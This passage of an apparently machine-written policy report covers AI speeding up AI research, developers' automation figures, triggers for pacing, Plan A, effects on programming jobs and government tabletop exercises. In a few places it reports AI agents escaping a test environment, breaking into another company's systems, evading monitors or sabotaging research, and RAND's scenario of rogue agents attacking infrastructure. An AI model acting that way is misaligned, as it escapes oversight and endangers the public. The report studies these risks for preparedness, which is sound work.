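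Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case inside the company, where models wrote so much code that human review became the new bottleneck. If extra review took 10% as much time as the original work, the speed-up in the example would fall from 1.56 to 1.35.

The formula is also a quick check on large claims. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. For research as a whole to go four times as fast, models would have to speed up at least 75% of the work, even if they did their part instantly. That is possible, because models now run and analyse experiments as well as write code, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk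 report, which relied on another staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and earlier METR studies had found that people answer such questions unreliably.

The formula leaves out the work that researchers can take on when they have time to spare, and that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 repairs that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The formula also leaves out the supply of chips. Experiments use a lot of them, and faster programming doesn't create more. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models. Finally, the formula describes a single moment, so it leaves out the feedback of recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build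 the next.

### When progress would feed itself

Economists at METR and several universities have worked out how strong that feedback would need to be. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the point at which progress would keep accelerating without any more people or computing power. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

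r × e × c > 1

Here *r* is the percentage gain in training efficiency from 1% more research effort. The researchers set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. *c* is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of training efficiency rises by one, which is about 6.5. *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from using a model that scores one ECI point higher. With these values of *r* and *c*, *e* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

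For AI progress to continue by itself, a model that scores one point higher must make research about 15% more productive. The extra research could then find enough efficiency to gain another point. This is a demanding test for an ordinary upgrade, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which raised the score by one point.

The researchers estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point by spreading the fourfold increase that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. At 9%, each point gained would lead to a little over half a point more, which would lead to about a third of a point, and the effect would fade. They consider the fourfold figure too high, so the real feedback was probably weaker.

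However, the result depends heavily on how fast training efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may also be growing much faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. The researchers also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. Officials can reasonably assume that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but not that it is many years away.

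If faster AI research does begin, it may be confined to work that a computer can check. When Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much faster the model can make a small training program run. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But a real training system has parts that are already fairly efficient, and a part that runs at 50% of its maximum speed can only double in speed. Progress could therefore come in spurts that stop when the easy gains run out.

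### What developers' own figures show

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Epoch AI developed the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large portions under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

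An index of this kind measures who does the work, which doesn't show how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and changed nothing else, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The method also has weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that developers have no standard way to measure AI's share of the work, and that AI systems may end up rating work that AI produced. The rise from February to August is still hard to dismiss, since Anthropic used the same scale throughout.

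OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These increases may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers handed over. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The 25% rate is surprisingly low given that OpenAI's models win programming contests.

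By October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of the agents a day at public prices. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that answer implies that the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a much smaller gain than Anthropic's staff reported, but it may be more believable because the question made people say what they would give up.

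The main ideas still come mostly from people. In interviews described in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's safety and later-stage training researchers credited people with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on initial training had developed some solutions with an agent. One of them thought he was still better than an agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

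Anthropic's evidence on judgment is mixed too. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive approach, and asked models what they would have done next. Another model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time.

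None of this has yet led to a sustained doubling of the overall pace. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the same Russian report. That is about 17% faster, but it covers a different period and may include different models.

A government that watches only the pace of new models may notice too late that AI improvements have begun to build on each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number similar to the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The paper finds that this can start before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that fast progress can also happen without it.

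### Triggers for faster research

The most specific proposal for triggers predates these figures. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, considers AI dangerous once it can triple a developer's pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a given model used to halve every year, it would then halve every four months and fall to an eighth within a year. He thinks this would probably require AI to automate over 75% of research tasks. By the formula above, if AI did exactly 75% of the work, it would have to do that work nine times as fast to triple the overall pace.

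Davidson wants developers to act earlier, pausing when the pace of progress has doubled unless they have strong security, good monitoring of their models and outside approval for major decisions. To avoid reacting to a lucky year, he would normally wait until three years' worth of progress had taken 18 months. If AI was very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months would be enough. Progress could also jump suddenly, so he adds a test of about ten research tasks. A model that completed five of them would need a closer look.

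He wrote this as a rough note for developers, and figures such as 2 and 3 are judgment calls. Measuring the pace and testing the model is still a good combination for governments, because the two can fail in different ways. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests other useful measures, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to machines instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them.

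The thresholds here are illustrative:

| Trigger | Source of the figures | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads more than half of the measured research work at two developers | Developers' indexes, checked by outsiders | Ask for monthly figures, interview staff and review the contingency plan twice as often |
| The best ECI score rises 14 points in six months, double the recent pace | Epoch AI, plus tests of unreleased models | Ask independent experts whether AI caused the rise, and prepare a decision on pacing |
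| One developer makes a year's worth of software progress in six months, and outsiders agree that AI caused it | The developer's own measurements | Check the developer's security, tell allies and start the pacing decision |
| An AI system sabotages research or evades its monitors | Incident reports | Treat it as a control incident at once, whatever the pace |

Almost all these figures come from the developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that the public depends on patchy, voluntary releases of information, and that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. OpenAI wants the law to make developers report such information. A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on unreleased models that have shown they can materially speed up AI research unprompted.

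### Conditional pacing

When a trigger is met, a government needs a response between doing nothing and stopping all AI research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offers one option, a form of "pacing" that would start only if research automation became dangerous. The government would first specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A developer that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

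Anthropic, for example, used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in one week of July, according to its figures. Raising that share to 20% would cut the computing power left for other research from 94% to 80%, a reduction of about 15%. Development would slow but not stop, and customers would keep the models they already had. However, a company could relabel ordinary research as safety research, and even honest staff may disagree about how to classify some projects.

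The think tank's researchers are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly. They therefore recommend preparations that would be worth having anyway, and they judge each one by five criteria. It should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
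- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous
- avoid putting cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The researchers want developers to publish much more about how far they have automated their research, but they would legally require public disclosure only of information about managing risks. This leaves a gap in the proposal, because a threshold is of little use if the developer closest to it can stop publishing the figure. A confidential report to the government would be a reasonable compromise, since it would protect commercial secrets and still let officials see when a developer crosses the threshold.

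Political support for pacing AI development is weak in Washington. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and a broader slowdown. Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Governments would find it hard to rely on this, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Amodei's company, Anthropic, says a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up.

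### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project tries to solve that problem with an international agreement. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, describes what would happen until 2040 if the US government made only good decisions about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work:

1. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
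2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing.
3. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it for both countries at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant people, and use these systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

The project doubts that the agreement would last, so it didn't propose a permanent stop. New START, the nuclear treaty between the US and Russia, weakened after the invasion of Ukraine and expired in 2026. Chips also improve, so within a few decades a small, hidden laboratory might be able to train a dangerous model. The project calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

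thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, collects the main objections. Many critics don't expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, any time soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to start. Thezvi disagrees, but accepts that anyone who shares this view should oppose the plan. Others think that neither the American nor the Chinese government would ever agree to it, or that controlling computing power would require an authoritarian state. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects for the opposite reason. He thinks people and AI systems working together would probably settle on the wrong safety methods, and would prefer a complete shutdown.

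A contingency plan can't depend on Washington and Beijing reaching the most ambitious arms-control agreement in history. Thezvi's reply to doubts about the two governments, "Not with that attitude", doesn't answer them. His better argument is that the US response to Mythos would also have sounded fantastical a few months before it happened. But it is unclear how much the two governments could verify. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector standing outside one can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

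Some parts of Plan A are worth starting anyway because they take a long time. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an earlier guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh recommends a register of AI chips and a way to refit data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Governments could then stop training without shutting off the services that customers use. The work would need a few thousand trained installers and auditors, and no government could find them in the month after a trigger. Marsh also suggests a first agreement in which the US and China show each other their progress and let each other check large data centres, without either side accepting any limits.

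### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China have taken a much smaller step. After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

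This kind of channel could prevent a misunderstanding, though it can't slow anyone's research. If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials could explain what had happened before the other side treated it as an attack. To be useful in a crisis, the channel needs named people on both sides who answer at night, and an agreed description of the events that each side will report. The dialogue would also be a good place to discuss Marsh's first agreement.

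Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges disputes. Officials in both countries could at least try to agree on those terms while nobody is under pressure to apply them.

### What has happened to programming jobs

Evidence about jobs comes more slowly, and so far it suggests a problem for beginners more than for programmers in general. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who have tracked American employment by age and occupation, reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement of workers. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

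AI may not be the only cause. Many of the exposed jobs can be done from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners for such jobs because training people remotely is hard. The researchers tested this explanation in the first version of their study, in 2025, by leaving out occupations suited to remote work, and the pattern remained. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although a comparison between occupations can't prove that AI caused the rest.

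The age pattern makes sense, since beginners often get well-defined tasks. A company can also save money by not replacing people who leave, which is easier than dismissing experienced staff. But if many companies stop training beginners, they will have fewer senior engineers in ten years to review what the models write.

AI's effects across the whole economy are still small. In a 2026 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and output by 0.8%. If by productivity they meant output per worker, those forecasts imply about 0.6% fewer workers. Losses in one occupation could be much larger than this average.

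### More code, but not as much more software

Programmers are producing more code. GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, recorded about one billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

The amount of finished software has risen far less. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The speed-up formula offers one explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% gain in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work. The remaining work would include testing, review and deciding what to build. (This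 is only a rough check, because 180% is the highest of the study's estimates.)

This is one reason a model can win every programming contest without replacing programmers as quickly. A contest supplies a complete description of the problem and an automatic judge, while at work somebody has to describe the problem and judge the solution. Companies also take time to change how they operate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the work AI could do at the same cost as people from the work it actually does, because regulation and slow adoption can keep people employed.

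The number of programming jobs also depends on demand for software. If a model makes a software team 1.56 times as productive, each product needs only 64% as much labour. The number of jobs then stays the same if customers buy 56% more software, and falls if they buy less. Cheaper software could well attract new customers, such as small businesses that could never afford their own. But the finding on downloads suggests that producing more software doesn't automatically bring in more users.

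### Which support, and when to start it

Governments already have most of the tools they would need to support programmers, but each tool helps different people. The triggers in the table are examples.

| Support | Whom it helps | Main weakness | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Longer unemployment benefits** | Programmers who lose their jobs | Usually misses graduates who have never had one | New claims from software workers are 25% higher than a year earlier for three months |
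| **Wage insurance**, which covers part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one | People who accept lower-paid work | Pays nothing until they find a job | Half of dismissed programmers who find work earn at least 20% less |
| **Subsidies for first jobs** | Beginners | Can pay companies for people they would have hired anyway | Employment of programmers aged 22 to 25 falls 10% compared with other workers of that age, for two quarters |
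| **Retraining** | People who leave programming | AI may also learn the new job | Programmers' vacancies fall by a quarter while another occupation reports lasting shortages |
| **Payments to everyone** | The whole population | Enormous cost | Wages fall as a share of national income for two years while the economy grows |

The subsidy for first jobs fits the current evidence best. Most governments watch unemployment claims, but these would leave out much of the damage because graduates who can't find work often can't claim benefits.

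A subsidy for employing young programmers could cost much less if it paid only for added jobs. Suppose a country would normally employ 50,000 programmers aged 22 to 25, and 19% of those jobs, or 9,500, have disappeared. Even if a subsidy of $10,000 for every young programmer restored all the missing jobs, it would cost $500 million, or more than $52,000 per restored job. If the government paid only for jobs above the number each company had in the previous year, the cost could be as low as $95 million. Companies might cheat by dismissing people before their jobs are counted, so the government should use payroll records from before it announces the scheme.

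Plan A goes much further, with a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033. For the current population of the United States, that would cost about $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal government's total spending in 2025. In the scenario, the government can afford it because AI makes the economy grow by double- or even triple-digit percentages every year. A government should not promise such a payment before the growth appears, but it could work out in advance how to pay everyone quickly.

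The labour ministry is better placed to run these measures than the officials handling the security emergency. It should ask the statistics agency for monthly payroll figures by age and occupation, since an annual survey could miss most of a year's decline. Each measure also needs a condition for ending it, such as the figure recovering past its threshold and staying there for two quarters.

Some thresholds may be crossed before any announcement. The American gap of 19% covers all the most exposed occupations, not only programming. If the gap for young programmers is similar, the United States has already crossed the illustrative 10% threshold for subsidising first jobs.

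## Testing the plan before it is needed

A plan that looks complete can still fail on the first evening because a phone number is out of date or a law has expired. Officials can look for such faults with four kinds of test, which take very different amounts of effort. The amounts in the table are illustrative.

| Test | Effort | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Desk check** of legal powers and contact lists | Two people for two days | Missing powers, vacant posts, wrong phone numbers | Whether the people on the list would actually decide anything |
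| **Replay** of the plan against a past case | Five people for a day | Triggers that start too late, warnings that reach the wrong person | Whether the plan would cope with a very different event |
| **Tabletop exercise**, in which officials talk through an invented crisis | A dozen players for a day, plus weeks of preparation | Disputes over who decides, information that nobody has | Whether anyone could carry out the orders |
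| **Live drill** of one function, such as emergency repair | Some staff time over several weeks | How long the work really takes | Whether starting it was the right decision |

Officials should start with the cheap tests, since a dozen senior people should not have to spend a day discovering a wrong phone number.

### The desk check

An official who did not write the plan goes through it line by line and asks for proof. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting by asking who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, which agency would be responsible, whom it would consult, and which legal powers would let it stop the model.

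The official should read the law or agreement behind each step and note when it expires. For example, the Defense Production Act and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act were both due to expire before the end of 2026.

Contact lists need checking just as carefully. Suppose a warning has to pass through six people in turn, each with a 90% chance of answering the phone. The warning gets through only 53% of the time (0.9^6). Giving each person a deputy who is equally likely to answer raises the chance to 99% at each link and 94% for the whole chain. The official can find out the real percentages only by calling everyone on the list at an inconvenient hour.

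Governments have often built their networks of contacts too late. Mengesha and colleagues cite research from Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that officials formed these networks during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19.

In 2026, a red team looked for faults in Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, much like a desk check on a far larger scale. Such a challenge is useful because departments have reasons to overrate themselves, but without AI scenarios this review could not show whether Britain could handle a newly announced model.

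### Replaying April and June 2026

In a replay, one person reads out the timeline of a real event entry by entry, and the others apply the plan using only what officials knew at that point. A replay would expose at least three faults in the illustrative one-page plan for emergency repairs.

The first concerns the page's trigger, which requires proof that a model can break into a simulated company network. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was about flaws in common software, so officials might have argued about whether it was enough, or waited for AISI's test results. The trigger would work better if it also covered a developer reporting serious, unrepaired flaws in software that public bodies use.

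The second fault is the time limit. If the owner had ordered repairs on 8 April, the order would have lapsed on 8 May unless somebody renewed it. Software makers were far behind with their repairs in April, and Fable 5 came out on 9 June, a month after the order would have lapsed. The owner therefore needs a reminder a few days before the order lapses, with a count of the flaws not yet repaired.

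The June timeline shows a third gap, which is that the plan has no instructions for a finance minister who receives a warning. Amazon's chief executive gave his to the treasury secretary, but the head of the cybersecurity agency is responsible for the plan. One sentence would fix this, such as "anyone who receives a warning about a model passes it to the duty officer within 30 minutes". The warning also came on a Thursday and the order on a Friday evening, so the plan needs a list of testers who can work on a weekend at short notice.

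Planners can also change one lucky detail and run the replay again. The US Treasury could ask what it would have done in April if most of the bank chiefs had not already been in Washington. A finance ministry abroad could ask a similar question about its own minister, since finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington the following week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that most had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but that Mythos dominated the talks. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said she didn't think a governance framework for such models existed. A central bank replaying that week should check what its governor could have said based on its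 plan.

Replaying the events of April and June is an easy test of a plan written with them in mind. A fairer test uses an event the writers did not study, such as the December warning about encryption.

### Live drills

A drill measures how long a task takes when people perform it. To test emergency repair, the cybersecurity agency can order public bodies to install an ordinary software update that is already due, using the emergency procedure. It then records when half of the machines have the update, when nine in ten have it, and which ones still lack it a month later. Planners who had assumed the installation would take eight days could find that their own public bodies need closer to 50.

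To test how quickly outside experts can be called in, the lead official can message everyone on the reserve list on a Friday evening and count how many could start by noon the next day. If the government needs 12 people and only nine of the 36 on the list say yes, the list would need 48 names at that rate.

A drill can also test part of a restriction. A developer could set up a few hundred test accounts, some marked as foreign and some as belonging to vetted defenders, and officials could ask the developer to cut off only the foreign ones. Such a drill would have exposed Anthropic's problem in June without cutting off any real customers.

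Larger exercises can show what happens when several functions compete for the same people, but they take much longer to arrange than a drill of one function. In July 2026 the British government announced that it would hold its largest home defence exercise in several decades in 2027, UK Defence Journal reported. If AI models keep coming out at the 2026 pace, several new ones could be released while officials prepare one exercise of that size.

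### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

Tabletop exercises fall between replays and drills in cost, and have more published results for AI than any other kind of test. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of them called "Day After AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one invented crisis, held over two months from spring 2025.

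Each run lasted two hours, and players did not have to prepare. They acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. The scenario took place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

In the first turn, players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The facilitator asked the players whom they suspected, how the United States should respond, and how it could prevent another attack.

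The second turn took place a week later. AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. They had since spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. Their motives were unknown. Players discussed what to do and looked back at their earlier advice.

#### Where players agreed and where they stalled

All four groups wanted to know quickly who had attacked and whether more attacks were coming. They also wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, backups for essential services, and a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI.

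However, the players struggled to choose a response without knowing who was responsible. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might want China in a broad coalition. If the cause was a rogue AI, both countries would have to lock down their networks together. The government could not easily mobilise against China while asking for its help.

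Players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. When deciding what to switch off, they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on it. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

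After a model announcement, the missing fact is more likely to be whether the developer's claim is true. Officials could get stuck in the same way unless the plan already lists what to do while the claim is unverified.

#### How much the runs can show

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, and that the RAND analysts who watched the games picked out the key issues from notes. They do not claim that the resulting list of capabilities is complete, and would want many more runs before judging which policies are best.

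The mix of players also makes the exercise better evidence of what informed people find confusing than of what a real cabinet would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth group. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, most of them junior.

RAND plans to rerun the scenario and give players a capability they lacked before, such as a fast way to identify the attacker. This would be a much stronger test because researchers could see whether the capability changed the players' decisions. Players in any crisis will ask for better information, but that doesn't prove they would use it well.

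### Exercises by governments and financial authorities

The closest published match to a sudden model announcement is a table-top exercise run in three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions, which RAND's European branch designed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using an invented model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

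The officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They could not test the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. They had no baseline assessment of which critical systems were most exposed, so they could not decide which to protect first. They thought specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a broad warning or silence. The fictional government had invested in the developer, which made all this harder because acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake. A country that funds a national AI company should therefore give the decision to restrict its model to someone who does not also manage the investment.

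An exercise about a biological threat raised a similar question about restrictions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Players' advice depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better surveillance and early warning of disease, which would also help in a pandemic unrelated to AI.

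Other exercises have concentrated on sharing information. CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes a four-hour session with more than 50 experts from agencies and companies. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency later held a second exercise and planned to use the lessons in a guide to working together on such incidents. One difficulty is that such a large group can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, as josephtlucas points out in *Thoughts*, a blog post about the first exercise. In a game, players may freely share information that their lawyers would hold back in a real incident.

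Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately.

Financial authorities have done the most to repeat their exercises. On 18 May 2026, the G7 countries finished rehearsing their response to a large cyberattack on all their financial systems at once. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 CROSS BORDER COORDINATION EXERCISE (CBCE)* (2026) explains that finance ministries, central banks and regulators tested improvements identified in earlier exercises, including one in 2024. The published account describes no AI element and gives no results.

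In October G7 finance ministers agreed to hold tabletop exercises on frontier AI as well. A Japanese official said the results would help authorities test existing procedures and revise their manuals, and that private banks might join, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. Possible scenarios include a cyberattack strengthened by AI and an attack on the infrastructure that AI depends on, according to a Financial Times report relayed by LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026). Both begin with an attack. A scenario that begins with an announcement would be worth adding, since that is how the banks' problem started in April.

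### What developers rehearse in private

AI companies run exercises too. In October, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI incident. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* relays two possible causes: a group of AI agents escaping from a company's test environment, and an attacker finding a new way to misuse an available model. Several people in the industry expected a major incident within six to 12 months.

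An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" but said it does not consider the scenarios inevitable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the AI companies' planning concerns the political aftermath, including how to brief Congress before angry lawmakers write new rules, according to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*.

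All three accounts rely on Axios, so little is known about what the companies tested or learned. A company has good reason to rehearse a public backlash, but a government needs to know other things, such as how fast the company could switch off one function and whom it would call first. Officials should invite developers to the government's exercises and ask them these questions. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the American think tank CNAS, recommends regular exercises of this kind with government, companies and non-profit organisations.

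### A one-day exercise

The following exercise needs about 12 players, a facilitator and a notetaker. It uses a fictional AI developer, Larkfield, based in the players' country. A country with no leading developer should place Larkfield in an allied country and replace the decision on restricting its model with a request for access to it. The players should hold the posts listed in the plan or be deputies to those who do. They also need a legal adviser, a technical tester, someone who runs hospital computer systems, and a person who has worked for a developer to play Larkfield. The players get the plan in advance but not the scenario.

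The facilitator gives out four injects, pieces of new information that change the situation:

1. **A rumour (9:00; Thursday evening in the story).** A journalist asks for comment on a leaked message from a Larkfield engineer. It claims that an unreleased model "does my whole job" and has found flaws in software that banks use. Larkfield's press office does not answer.
2. **The announcement (10:30; the following Monday, day 0).** Larkfield claims that its new model programs as well as the best humans and completed a simulated attack on a company network in 9 of 10 runs. Customers will get it in ten days. The company does not describe the harness or mention how often the model could start again within a run.
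3. **An independent test (13:00; day 7).** Government testers report 2 successes in 10 with their standard harness and 8 in 10 with Larkfield's. When defenders watched the network, the model failed every time. An older public model succeeded once in 10 runs with Larkfield's harness.
4. **A rival abroad (14:30; day 45).** A foreign company publishes an open-weight model that matches Larkfield's on the same network. Operators have installed 70% of the urgent fixes. If the players agreed a staged release with Larkfield, it has 15 days left to run.

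| Inject | Decision due | Owner | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rumour** | Within 30 minutes: who calls Larkfield, and should the plan's owner be on alert? | The cybersecurity agency's duty officer | Nobody calls because nothing is official yet, or three people call |
| **Announcement** | Within an hour: should public bodies start emergency repairs? | The head of the cybersecurity agency | The order lists nothing to repair, or the public statement repeats "9 of 10" as a fact |
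| **Independent test** | Within an hour: should the government seek a staged release before day 10? | The minister whom the law authorises, advised by the lead official | Players argue over which score is right until the deadline passes, or restrict the model without a law or an end date |
| **Rival abroad** | Within 45 minutes: should the limits on Larkfield's model end, and what happens to unrepaired machines? | The lead official for the limits; the head of the cybersecurity agency for the machines | The limits continue out of habit, or nobody knows which machines still lack the fixes |

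The third inject is the hardest. Some players will treat 2 in 10 as proof that Larkfield exaggerated and want to cancel the repairs. The repairs are still needed, because the model did complete the attack, and an attacker can try again or build a better harness. The model's failures against active defenders are a reason to put poorly defended organisations first. The older model also succeeded once, so restricting Larkfield's model would not remove the danger completely, but it would keep a far more reliable tool from attackers.

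The fourth inject comes much earlier than the four to seven months AISI's estimate suggests, so players who based their repair deadlines on that estimate have to shorten them. It also removes most of the reason for limiting Larkfield's model.

If the morning goes too smoothly, the facilitator can add that attackers have already used one of the flaws, since players can't count on having time to respond before that happens. LB.ua reports that attackers exploited a flaw before or on the day of its publication in more than 70% of cases in 2026, compared with about 20% in 2018.

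From 15:45 the players review the day. Each person should first write down, alone, the moment when they were least sure who was in charge. If the discussion comes first, junior players may just agree with the most senior person.

### The scoring sheet

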